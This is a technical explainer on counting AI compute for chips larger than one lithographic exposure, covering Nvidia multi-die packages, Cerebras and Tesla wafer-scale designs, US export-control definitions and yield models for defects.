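# Measuring AI compute when chips are larger than a single lithographic exposure

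## Chips beyond the lithographic limit and the rules that count them

AI compute is the computing work of training and running AI models and, by extension, the hardware that does it. Governments restrict exports of the hardware, lawmakers attach legal obligations to models that took a lot of computing to train, and researchers use total worldwide compute to forecast progress in AI. All of them either count processors or rely on someone else's count.

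Until recently, a processor usually contained one die, a rectangular piece of silicon that carries a circuit and is cut from a larger wafer. An ordinary die cannot be larger than the area a lithography machine prints in one exposure, about 858 mm². This limited the size of a chip, and most leading AI chips were close to the limit. Some processors now exceed it but are still sold as one unit. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors, joins two dies into a single processor, and Cerebras sells a processor the size of a dinner plate.

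### One exposure at a time

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in leading factories. *Lithography principles*, by the Dutch manufacturer ASML, describes how a machine projects a pattern onto it. Light passes through a mask, or reticle, which holds a blueprint of the pattern. Optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. At the end of the process, the wafer holds a grid of identical fields with narrow scribe lines between them, and the factory cuts along these lines to separate the dies.

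The mask sets the size of the field. Van Gerven reported in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (2024) that a standard mask is six inches (152 mm) square and a standard field is 26 by 33 mm. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold in both directions, so a full field takes up 104 by 132 mm of the mask, leaving only a modest border. The area of a standard field, 858 mm², is the reticle limit.

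Nvidia's data-centre dies had been close to that limit for years. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, by the Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024), lists the areas of earlier dies as 815 mm² for the Volta generation, 826 mm² for Ampere and 814 mm² for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Each is 95 or 96% of the limit. The transistor count rose from 21 billion to 80 billion over the same period, entirely through denser packing, because the dies had almost no room to grow.

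The lithographic limit depends on the equipment and will soon vary more. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, print finer detail but shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction. With today's masks, that halves the field to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². A larger die then needs two exposures stitched together. Jain, Wöltgens and Gupta, in *Design Enablement of Low-Cost Stitching in High-NA EUV Patterning*, kept the finest wiring out of a strip two micrometres wide along the seam and estimated that this reduces performance by about 1% in single-core designs. ASML (2026) and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for both Nvidia and Cerebras, jointly announced a plan for 12-inch masks that would remove the stitching constraint. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production readiness by 2033, while TSMC intends to use High-NA machines in volume from 2030. Anyone who measures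 silicon in "reticles" during those years will have to state which reticle size they mean.

### Why designers want more silicon in one unit

According to Tirumala and Wong, Nvidia builds each die up to the lithographic limit because communication inside a processor is the densest, has the least delay and takes the least energy. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on running language models on Cerebras hardware, gives rough magnitudes. Two dies connected through a circuit board exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second and use tens of picojoules per bit, while two dies on the same wafer exchange tens of terabytes a second and use a few tenths of a picojoule per bit.

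Language models make heavy use of such connections. To produce one token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, a system has to read essentially the whole model from memory, which can be tens of gigabytes. Producing thousands of tokens a second for one user would require hundreds of terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. An ordinary graphics processor (GPU) provides several terabytes a second, according to He and colleagues. Adding GPUs lets a company serve more users at once but does much less to speed up each user's answer. A larger piece of silicon has room for more memory beside the arithmetic circuits, where bandwidth is plentiful.

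### Three ways past the limit

The most conventional way past the limit is the multi-die package, in which a manufacturer makes several dies separately and joins them in one housing. Nvidia's Blackwell processor has two dies, each about as large as the limit allows, for a total of just over 1,600 mm² and 208 billion transistors. The link between the dies carries 10 terabytes a second, more than five times the 1.8 terabytes a second available for communicating with other GPUs. Nvidia cites the internal link's bandwidth to justify calling the pair "a unified single GPU".

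In a second method, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, discards the failures and wires the good ones together on a wafer-sized carrier. Tesla's Dojo training tile, which Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production* covered in 2024, is made this way, with 25 dies in a 5-by-5 array designed to act like a single processor. Each die measures 645 mm² and has 354 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla details how it finds punishing defective cores*. A tile therefore has 8,850 cores and about 16,100 mm² of working silicon, ten times the area of a Blackwell processor. Tesla has continued the line, with Dojo 3 appearing in Tom's Hardware's November 2026 report on the company's chip roadmap.

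TSMC offers both kinds of assembly and states their sizes in reticles. CoWoS is its packaging technology for setting dies and memory stacks side by side, and SoW-X is a system-on-wafer product at least as large as the Dojo tile. TSMC (2026) announced the plans below in April. Each area is the number of reticles multiplied by 858 mm².

| Production | Technology | Size in reticles | Approximate area |
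|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (current) | CoWoS | 5.5 | 4,700 mm² |
| 2028 | CoWoS | 14 | 12,000 mm² |
| 2029 | CoWoS | more than 14 | more than 12,000 mm² |
| 2029 | SoW-X | 40 | 34,300 mm² |

These areas include room for memory. TSMC expects the 14-reticle package to hold about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor in most AI hardware. Ten dies at the reticle limit total 8,580 mm². Treating "14 reticles" as fourteen compute dies would overcount the package's compute by 40%.

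Cerebras does not cut the wafer at all. It released its first wafer-scale processor in 2019, after others, including Trilogy Systems in the 1980s, had tried to build one and failed. For Cerebras, TSMC runs wires across the scribe lines, which a factory normally keeps clear for the saw, so that neighbouring fields can exchange data. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the current design, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), as a grid of 12 by 7 fields, 84 in all.

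The Cerebras share prospectus (2026) gives the chip's area as 46,225 mm², a square 21.5 cm on a side, with 4 trillion transistors on a TSMC 5-nanometre process. Of its 970,000 cores, 900,000 are enabled, because the chip includes spares to replace defective ones. Its 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory have a bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second. Data enters and leaves the wafer much more slowly, at 150 gigabytes a second, which Xie and colleagues consider the weakest part of the design.

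Multiplying the WSE-3's 84 fields by the reticle limit would overstate its silicon area by more than half. The chip measures 46,225 mm², so each field is about 550 mm², well short of a full exposure, and the total area equals 54 full reticles. Writers also use the word "wafer-scale" loosely. He and colleagues apply it to both the Cerebras chip and the Dojo tile, although only the tile was assembled from separate dies.

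### Amounts and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The two are often confused. Nvidia's slides and the SemiAnalysis articles both use "PFLOPs" for speeds in petaFLOP/s, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. An H100 runs at about 1 petaFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would complete 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a processor half as fast would take two days to do the same amount.

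The speed on a data sheet is a peak, reached only when every arithmetic circuit is busy on every clock cycle. No processor sustains it, because real programs spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves, and it depends on software as much as on hardware. In tests by He and colleagues on the WSE-2, the previous Cerebras wafer, language models ran 100 to 200 times faster with the team's own software than with one existing system, and 200 to 400 times faster than with another, although the wafer's peak speed was the same in every run. The gap was extreme because both existing systems were designed for other kinds of hardware and were poorly suited to a wafer.

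Many AI processors can skip an operation when one of the numbers is zero, and manufacturers often advertise the peak speed this would give on data with many zeros. Peak dense performance excludes that speedup. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOP/s for the WSE-3, which Xie and colleagues trace to an assumption that seven in eight operations can be skipped. The dense figure is one eighth of that, 15.6 petaFLOP/s.

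### Who counts, and what they count

US export controls score each processor by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines its peak dense speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. The score helps determine whether a seller needs a licence. It depends on packaging, because two dies in one package get a single combined score, twice what each would get in its own package. Cerebras tells investors that it can export its products only with a licence or under a licence exception.

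AI laws mostly focus on training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds in this unit. The total doesn't depend on how the hardware is divided into chips, but estimates of it can. Outsiders rarely see a developer's own count of operations, so they may multiply the number of chips by peak speed, utilisation and running time. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. So would 64 WSE-3s at the same utilisation over the same period. An analyst who knew only that the developer had used "64 chips" could underestimate the total by a factor of sixteen by assuming they were H100s.

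Forecasters track the size and growth of the world's stock of AI hardware. Counting units misleads them when the unit changes. If every buyer of a one-die Hopper switched to a two-die Blackwell, unit shipments would stay flat while the amount of silicon shipped doubled. Forecasters usually correct for this by converting hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it on a stated measure.

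The last four words of that definition cause most of the difficulty. For example, a WSE-3 counts as one chip but does dense 16-bit arithmetic about as fast as sixteen H100s, and the ratio is different on other measures. The H100 speed and memory figures below come from *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025).

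| Measure | H100 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | 46,225 mm² | 57 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 4 trillion | 50 |
| Peak dense 16-bit speed | about 1 petaFLOP/s | 15.6 petaFLOP/s | 16 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3 terabytes/s | 21 petabytes/s | 7,000 |
| Memory capacity | 80 gigabytes | 44 gigabytes | 0.55 |

The memory rows compare HBM beside the H100's die with memory circuits on the Cerebras wafer itself. These are different technologies, but each normally holds the model while it runs. Published sources get the speed row wrong more often than any other. Kundu and colleagues themselves compare the wafer's advertised 125 petaFLOP/s with the H100's dense figure, which makes one wafer look equivalent to 125 H100s.

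The rows also change by different amounts over time. In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3 Turbo, which is the same silicon run at twice the clock speed and roughly twice the power (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*). If the eight-to-one ratio still applies to its advertised 250 petaFLOP/s, the Turbo matches about 31 H100s in arithmetic. Its memory bandwidth also doubles, to that of about 14,000 H100s. Its area, transistor count and 44 gigabytes of memory are unchanged, and it is still one chip.

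## Deciding what counts as one chip

An engineer who says "chip" may mean the die, while a buyer usually means the package, the finished part that goes onto a circuit board. Data-centre operators often order by the server or the rack, and chipmakers plan production in wafers. A 300 mm wafer has room for either a single WSE-3 or roughly sixty dies close to the reticle limit in size, which is enough for thirty Blackwells at two dies each if every die works.

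Any of these units will do for adding up the speed of a fleet. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of Nvidia's Rubin processors, the generation after Blackwell. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026), the rack holds 72 packages, each with two dies and an advertised speed of 50 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia also offers Rubin for eight-package servers, so the same 72 packages could fill nine servers.

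| Unit | Number of units | Speed per unit (petaFLOP/s) | Total (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 144 | 25 | 3,600 |
| Package | 72 | 50 | 3,600 |
| Eight-package server | 9 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Rack | 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

Total memory, silicon area and transistor count work the same way. The total is wrong only if the count and the speed refer to different units. For example, multiplying 144 dies by the speed of one package gives 7,200 petaFLOP/s, twice the true figure.

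Per-chip figures and comparisons between generations depend on what counts as one chip. A Rubin package exchanges 3.6 terabytes a second with other GPUs, double the 1.8 of a Blackwell package. An analyst who counted Rubin by the die and Blackwell by the package would get 1.8 for both and conclude that bandwidth had not improved. The choice also determines which connections are internal to a chip. Blackwell's 10-terabyte-per-second link between dies is a chip-to-chip link only if each die counts as a chip. The most serious consequences are legal, because a limit on per-chip performance can permit or restrict the same silicon depending on the definition.

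### What US export rules count

US controls on AI processors apply to the "integrated circuit". The relevant entry is 3A090 in the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods whose export may need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the entry's original criteria with simpler ones that use TPP, a score that adds up the performance of all the processing units on the integrated circuit.

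The regulations define several kinds of integrated circuit, but not "integrated circuit" on its own. In the version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* current in August 2026, a monolithic integrated circuit, such as an ordinary die, is one whose elements sit in or on "a single semiconducting piece of material", belong together indivisibly and perform the function of a circuit. A multichip integrated circuit consists of two or more monolithic circuits bonded to a common substrate, a sheet of base material that carries circuits or components. A separate definition covers three-dimensional circuits, whose connections run completely through a die or the layer beneath it.

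The general entry for integrated circuits, 3A001.a, includes multichip integrated circuits. Blackwell's two dies share a substrate, so they count as one integrated circuit with one score. The rules' second measure, performance density, is also consistent with counting them together, because it divides the score by the combined area of the logic dies.

Read literally, the definition of a substrate would also fit a circuit board, so a server board with eight processors would count as one chip. The regulations deal with boards and servers separately, as "electronic assemblies" and "computers", and control them when they contain a circuit over the limit. The definition of a hybrid integrated circuit, which combines circuits with other components, is a better guide to where a chip ends. A hybrid circuit must be replaceable as a whole and "not normally capable of being disassembled", which is true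 of a package but not of a rack.

Suppose a company designs a die with a TPP of 1,500, and the limit is 4,800. If it packages four of these dies separately, they count as four integrated circuits, each well under the limit, even on the same board. If it bonds all four to one substrate, they count as a single integrated circuit with a TPP of 6,000, which is over the limit. Their combined peak speed is the same either way. The distinction has some technical basis, because links inside a package are faster than links between packages, but TPP does not measure link speed.

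The company could therefore have its dies made in one place and packaged in another, and the factory that made them might never handle a product over the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives an example of this risk, in which a customer orders a circuit with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors and hires a packaging company to build it into something more powerful. At the time, 50 billion was the level at which factories had to look for signs of evasion.

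The bureau presumes that any advanced logic circuit exported by a factory or packaging company is a controlled AI processor unless the exporter can show otherwise. One way to show this is to use a packaging company approved by the bureau, which attests to the number of transistors in the finished package. The regulations define that number as the total across all advanced logic dies in the package. Circuits from approved designers are exempt from this presumption, and the first list of approved designers included Nvidia, Cerebras and Tesla.

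The plainest official wording on multi-die packages is in the same rule, in an entry on chip-design software. Under that entry, "multi-chip" includes multi-die and multi-chiplet circuits (a chiplet is a small die made to be combined with others), but the wording applies only there. For processors, nothing in 3A090 explicitly makes the package the unit, but the definition of a multichip circuit and the way the bureau counts transistors strongly support treating it that way.

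Once an exporter has established that a product needs a licence, the rules return to totals. According to the copy of the licensing rules on CustomsMobile, applicants must state the aggregate TPP of each export item, which is the sum of the TPP of each integrated circuit. A thousand of the four-die packages would have an aggregate TPP of 6 million. The regulations also define a "supercomputer" by its total speed, regardless of how many chips supply it. It must reach at least 100 petaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet.

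### Wafers that nobody has cut

Factories can export wafers before they are cut into dies. Under a note to 3A001.a, exporters must judge wafers, finished or unfinished, by the same parameters as integrated circuits once the function of their circuits is settled. Exporters therefore cannot avoid that entry by leaving the cutting to the customer. Applying the same rule to AI processors under 3A090 is a natural inference, but the note names only 3A001.a.

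The note does not mention adding up the dies on a wafer. Sixty of the hypothetical dies would score 1,500 each if the exporter counts them separately and 90,000 if it adds them together. Counting them separately is the more sensible reading, because the dies on an ordinary wafer share a piece of silicon but have no working connections to each other and are made to be separated. They are hardly "indivisibly associated", as the definition of a monolithic circuit requires.

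A WSE-3 is different because its fields are wired together. It fits the definition of a monolithic integrated circuit, which contains no size limit or reference to lithographic exposures. Its 84 fields therefore get one combined score.

### Tesla's die and tile

Packaging alone decided whether the controls applied to the four hypothetical dies, but some dies may be controlled however they are packaged. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 AI chip products against the controls and found that Tesla's D1, the die used in the Dojo tile, may need a full licence for export to China even as a single die. Tesla rates the D1 at 362 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 5,800.

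As a single multichip circuit, the 25-die tile would have a TPP of about 145,000. An exporter could not avoid the limit by treating the tile as 25 separate circuits, because each of them exceeds it. The choice of unit still affects the chip count, since a shipment of 40 tiles could be counted as 40 chips or 1,000.

CSET faced this problem throughout its dataset, which includes designs for processor cores, parts of chips, whole chips, multi-die packages and circuit boards. It labels each product by which of these it is. Anyone who reuses such data should keep the labels, since an average over the unlabelled rows would mix cores with boards.

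### Nvidia changes its mind twice

In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had been wrong to call Blackwell a single GPU, because each Blackwell is really two. Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, records him saying, "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong." Nvidia would count each die as a GPU from the Rubin generation onwards, but would not relabel Blackwell.

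Huang's reason for counting dies was how Nvidia names its systems. The number in a name such as NVL72 is the number of GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. Huang said the way Nvidia packages dies could change, and Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, was to have four dies per package. Such changes would not affect a count of dies. Huang's usage was confusing earlier in the speech, when he introduced a server board as eight GPUs, then held one up and called it two GPUs.

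The first Rubin rack was named the NVL144 under the new convention. SemiAnalysis explained at the time that it had 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell rack before it.

The keynote also compared purchases by the four largest cloud companies. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reported the figures as 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and, already by March 2025, 1.8 million Blackwell packages containing 3.6 million dies. Each Hopper has one die, so purchases had risen by 38% counted in packages or 177% counted in dies. The second figure is a fair measure of how much silicon the companies bought, but the die count is easy to mistake for a package count. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* gave the number as "nearly 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs". A reader who multiplied that by the published speed of a Blackwell, which is the speed of a package, would get twice the correct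 total. The transcript can't be used to check either report, because Huang made the comparison without reading the numbers aloud.

The new convention lasted less than a year. In January 2026 Nvidia renamed the Rubin rack NVL72 and went back to counting packages, though each package still has two dies. CRN Asia reported that Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, told journalists "we're just being consistent with how we've deployed and talked about" Blackwell. Nvidia's press release of 5 January uses the NVL72 name, and its product page lists 72 Rubin GPUs in the rack.

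Other names can still be misread. In the 2025 keynote, NVL576 was a single rack of Rubin Ultra, with 576 dies in 144 packages. By Nvidia's 2026 conference, SemiAnalysis (2026) was describing it as a system of several racks. The January press release uses another unit for Microsoft's data centres, which it says will grow to hundreds of thousands of "Vera Rubin Superchips". A Superchip is one conventional processor (CPU) joined to two Rubin packages, so 100,000 of them contain 200,000 GPUs by Nvidia's present convention and 400,000 by its previous one.

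### Recording a count

The first step is to record whether the source counted dies, packages, servers or racks. "GPU" is not specific enough, because it can mean a die or a package, and a product name needs a date beside it. If the source doesn't define its unit, the unit can often be worked out from its other figures. For example, a Rubin rack has an advertised speed of 3,600 petaFLOP/s and each "GPU" has 50, which implies 72 GPUs per rack. The rack holds 72 packages, so "GPU" must mean a package here.

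The next step is to record the number of dies per unit. This should include only the dies that do the computing, because every HBM stack is itself a pile of memory dies. The analyst can then work out the number of packages and the number of dies, and keep both. Applied to the examples above, the record looks like this:

| Published count | Packages | Dies per package | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million Hopper GPUs | 1.3 million | 1 | 1.3 million |
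| 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs (March 2025) | 1.8 million | 2 | 3.6 million |
| One Vera Rubin NVL144 (2025 name) | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| One Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026 name) | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| 100,000 Vera Rubin Superchips | 200,000 | 2 | 400,000 |
| One Dojo tile | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| One WSE-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The package is the unit to test against a US export limit, and the Dojo tile and the WSE-3 each count as one package. The die column is better for tracking how much silicon Nvidia sells, since its data-centre dies are all about the same size. It works badly for comparing manufacturers because their die sizes differ. Tesla's D1 is a fifth smaller than the H100's die, and Cerebras's WSE-3 is 57 times as large as the H100's, so a record that includes either company also needs a column for die area.

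## How defects change what a large chip can do

Every wafer has defects. A stray particle or a flaw in the silicon can break a transistor or a wire, and a larger chip is more likely to contain at least one defect. Manufacturers therefore design chips that still work with some of their parts switched off. The processor a customer buys has less working hardware than was built on the silicon, so an analyst who counts everything on the silicon will overestimate the chip's compute.

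### The chance of a chip with no defects

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. The simplest estimate assumes that defects fall randomly and independently, with an average density D. If we divide a die of area A into n tiny patches, each patch has a probability of about DA/n of containing a defect, so the chance that all are clean is (1 − DA/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−DA), where DA is the average number of defects per die.

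Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) puts the defect density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about 0.001 per mm², or 0.1 per cm². At that density, an 814 mm² die like the H100's has 0.81 defects on average and a 44% chance of having none. A 46,225 mm² wafer-scale chip has 46 on average, and its chance of having none is about 10⁻²⁰.

Real defects tend to cluster. For a given average defect density D and chip area A, clustering raises the yield because more of the defects fall on the same chips, leaving others clean. The negative binomial model allows for this by letting the expected number of defects vary from chip to chip. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for multi-die processors, gives the yield as (1 + DA/c)⁻ᶜ, where a smaller c means stronger clustering.

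| Assumption | Defect-free 814 mm² dies | Defect-free 46,225 mm² chips |
|---|---|---|
| Independent defects | 44% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Weak clustering (c = 5) | 47% | 1 in 110,000 |
| Strong clustering (c = 2) | 51% | 1 in 580 |

According to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, clustering effectively disappears once c exceeds 4 or 5. That is a fair rule for ordinary dies, where the choice of model changes the yield by a few percentage points, but it fails badly for a wafer, where the two formulas differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵ even at c = 5. The clustered figures for a wafer also depend on some entire wafers being almost free of defects, which a formula designed for much smaller chips may not predict reliably. Even so, every yield in the table is too low to be commercially viable.

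### How a wafer-scale chip survives

Trilogy raised more than $200 million for its failed wafer-scale project, according to Cerebras' *What is wafer-scale integration?*, which also lists Texas Instruments and ITT among the failures of the 1970s and 1980s. Trilogy wanted a chip 2.5 inches on a side. Even at today's defect density, fewer than 2% of chips that size would be free of defects. Trilogy had no way of handling defects, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier*.

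Makers of memory chips work around defects by building an array with more rows and columns of memory cells than the product needs, then leaving the faulty rows and columns unused. Cerebras applied this idea to processors, but it can drop a single core instead of a whole row.

A defect in a core usually makes the whole core unusable, so Cerebras makes its cores small, at about 0.05 mm² each. The corresponding unit in an H100, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor (SM), takes up roughly 6 mm². Cerebras also puts spare cores in every field of the wafer and switches off the cores that fail testing after manufacture.

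The cores form a grid in which each one passes data to its neighbours, so switching off a core leaves a gap in the network. Extra links bypass the gap and connect a nearby spare core. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* explains that the grid then appears uniform to software, and that spares in areas without defects stay off. Every customer gets a grid of the same size, however many defects the wafer has.

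*Cerebras WSE-3*, a simulation by Lal on a personal website, reconstructs how the current chip might work around defective cores. Lal guesses that each of the chip's 84 fields has 68 columns of 170 cores, with 12 spares in each column. If a core fails, a link skips over it and the cores beyond it move up one position in the logical grid, with a spare filling the last place. This layout gives 971,000 physical and 902,000 enabled cores, very close to Cerebras's own totals.

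Cerebras also builds some of the rerouting into the wafer. Xie and colleagues report that each batch of wafers gets a custom set of masks for the upper metal layers, with wiring that avoids defective areas. They explain that manufacturing varies less within a batch than between batches. Random defects fall in different places on every wafer, so a shared mask cannot be designed around them. Presumably the masks avoid weak spots that recur throughout the batch, and the configurable links route around the other defects.

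The custom masks add significantly to the price of a wafer, which is nominally about $20,000, but with them nearly 100% of the wafers are good enough to go into a server. According to Xie and colleagues, well below 50% of ordinary dies close to the reticle limit pass testing.

### Cerebras's comparison with a wafer of GPUs

In its article on yield, Cerebras compares its chip with a wafer of H100-sized dies, assuming the same defect density for both.

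| | Wafer of H100-sized dies | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per wafer | 72 | 1 |
| Total silicon | 58,608 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Expected defects | 59 | 46 |
| Silicon lost per defect | 6.2 mm² | 0.05 mm² |
| Total silicon lost | 361 mm² | 2.2 mm² |

Cerebras concludes that the GPU wafer loses 164 times as much silicon to defects as the WSE-3. The company sells the WSE-3 and wrote the article to persuade readers that it can make such a chip economically, so its inputs are worth checking. Kundu and colleagues print the same figures, but they took them from Cerebras, so their table does not independently confirm them.

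The calculation slightly favours Cerebras. The 6.2 mm² figure is the H100's area divided by its 132 enabled SMs, although the die physically has 144. For its own chip, Cerebras seems to have divided by all 970,000 physical cores. Using physical units for both reduces the GPU wafer's loss to 331 mm² and the ratio to 150. The GPU wafer in the comparison also has 27% more silicon. Per square millimetre of silicon, the ratio is about 119, which is still very large.

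Cerebras acknowledges some larger simplifications in the comparison, which puts every defect in a different core even though caches, memory controllers and the on-chip network may take up as much as half of a chip. A cluster of defects could also use up the spares and disable the whole chip.

A GPU's yield depends heavily on the part of the die outside the cores. An H100 can lose 12 SMs and still be sold, so if every defect hit an SM, almost every die would be saleable. If half the die had no protection, and any defect there was fatal, the yield would fall to exp(−0.407), or 67%. Designers can protect those parts too, so the model implies a yield between 67% and 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the "well below 50%" that Xie and colleagues report. Either they are counting only flawless dies, or large dies fail for reasons that the comparison leaves out.

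### 70,000 disabled cores for 46 defects

The comparison includes only the silicon that defects destroy directly, but Cerebras disables 70,000 of the WSE-3's 970,000 cores, about 1,500 for every expected defect. The disabled cores cover about 3,300 mm², as much as four H100 dies. Random variation in the number of defects can't explain so many spares, because if defects are independent, fewer than one wafer in 100,000 would have more than 80 defects.

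The H100 has 12 of its 144 SMs disabled, or 8.3%, compared with 7.2% of the WSE-3's cores. Cerebras advertises that 93% of the WSE-3's silicon is enabled, which it calls the highest share among leading AI processors, but the H100's share is 92%. The difference is only one percentage point, even though each defect loses a hundred times as much silicon on the H100 as on the WSE-3.

Some of the margin is needed because nobody can predict where defects will fall. A spare can only replace a nearby core, so every field needs its own spares even though the average field has about half a defect. Every field must also be repairable, because Cerebras cannot cut out a bad one. If each field had a 99% chance of being repairable, only 43% of wafers would be usable. For 99% of wafers to be usable, each field would need a 99.99% chance of being repairable.

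That still doesn't require 70,000 spares. If defects are independent, two spare rows per field instead of twelve would save about 99.8% of wafers under Lal's rules. Two rows are 1.2% of the cores, close to the share on Cerebras's first-generation chip, which WikiChip Fuse put at 1 to 1.5%. AIwire (2019) reported that spare cores and links together took up 1.5% of that chip's silicon. The share of spare cores has since grown at least fivefold, and Cerebras's article on yield does not explain why.

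Clusters of defects are one likely reason, since Lal's model leaves them out and Cerebras warns about them. Another is that some cores work but run too slowly or use too much power. Every core has to run at the product's advertised speed, so it may be worth disabling the weakest ones. The custom masks add little by comparison. A mask that avoided every random defect on all the wafers in a typical 25-wafer batch would rule out only about 1,200 cores.

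Some of the spares may also be for failures after delivery. Cerebras' *Building a Wafer-Scale Deep Learning Chip*, a slide deck about the first-generation chip, lists "in system hardware repairs" as a bonus of redundancy. The company's current product page, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, describes a "fail-in-place" design that shuts down flaws and routes around them. The number of cores Cerebras reserves for this is unknown. Clusters and weak cores seem a more likely explanation for most of the margin, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this or to calculate TSMC's defect density from the 70,000 disabled cores.

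### Testing dies before joining them

Manufacturers of multi-die packages can avoid most of this problem by testing the dies first. Suppose a company joins 814 mm² dies in pairs, needs every die to be flawless, and finds that 44% of them are. If it paired the dies without testing, only about 20% of packages would contain two flawless dies. Testing first lets it pair the flawless dies with each other and use all of them.

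The gain is much greater for Tesla's Dojo tile, which has 25 dies of 645 mm². At the same defect density, only about one in 10 million tiles built from untested dies would have no flawed dies. Testing the dies avoids this problem, and spare cores can make many of the imperfect dies usable. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) estimates yield for designs that use both methods. It treats a die as working if enough of its good cores can be connected.

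Assembly causes further losses. *Chiplet Actuary* calculates the yield of a single-die processor by multiplying the yields of the wafer, die, packaging and testing stages, but says this is too simple for a multi-die product, whose manufacturing is more complicated. A bad connection late in assembly can waste dies that had already passed their tests. If attaching each die to a tile succeeded 99% of the time and any failure ruined the tile, 22% of tiles would be lost, along with all the good dies on them.

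### Counting only the hardware that works

The right core count for calculating speed is the number enabled in the product. Using the number physically present overstates the speed of both chips by similar amounts.

| | H100 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical units | 144 SMs | 970,000 cores |
| Enabled units | 132 SMs | 900,000 cores |
| Share enabled | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Error from using physical units | +9.1% | +7.8% |

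Area and transistor counts have the same fault, because they include the disabled cores. If the WSE-3's 4 trillion transistors are spread evenly, about 3.7 trillion are in use. This correction is too small to explain why the chip has 57 times the area of an H100 but only 16 times its dense speed. Xie and colleagues attribute the low speed per square millimetre to the small cores, which Cerebras needs for yield. Memory also takes up half the wafer. Cerebras therefore probably loses more speed by making its cores small enough to tolerate defects than by disabling the defective ones.

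Core counts are useful only for comparisons within one design. Kundu and colleagues list 16,896 cores for the H100 and 900,000 for the WSE-3. The H100's cores are small arithmetic units, 128 in each enabled SM, while a Cerebras core is a complete processor with its own memory, so the ratio of the two counts, about 53, is not a useful comparison.

A manufacturer can also sell one design with different core counts. In 2006 Intel sold a two-core processor as the Core Duo, or as the Core Solo if one core was faulty. The industry calls this "down binning", and Cerebras tells investors that flawed chips have traditionally been either down-binned or discarded. An analyst therefore needs the specification of the exact product, not just the name of the die. Cerebras says its "current shipping product" has 900,000 active cores, a wording that allows for versions with more or fewer.

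The number of enabled cores can decide whether a product falls under an export limit. A hypothetical die with 144 cores has a TPP of 4,900 when all are enabled. With four cores permanently disabled, its TPP would be 4,764, just under a limit of 4,800. Its area would not change, so its performance density would also fall.

The record also has to include clock speed, because the WSE-3 Turbo has the same 900,000 enabled cores as the WSE-3 but runs at twice the clock speed. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives clock rates of roughly 1.4 GHz for the WSE-3 and 2.8 GHz for the Turbo.

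Yield matters most to forecasters who estimate chip production from wafer orders. At sixty dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers hold 600,000 large GPU dies. If only flawless dies can be sold, 264,000 reach customers. At the 67% yield above, about 400,000 do. The same number of Cerebras wafers produces nearly 10,000 processors, and that estimate is much less uncertain.

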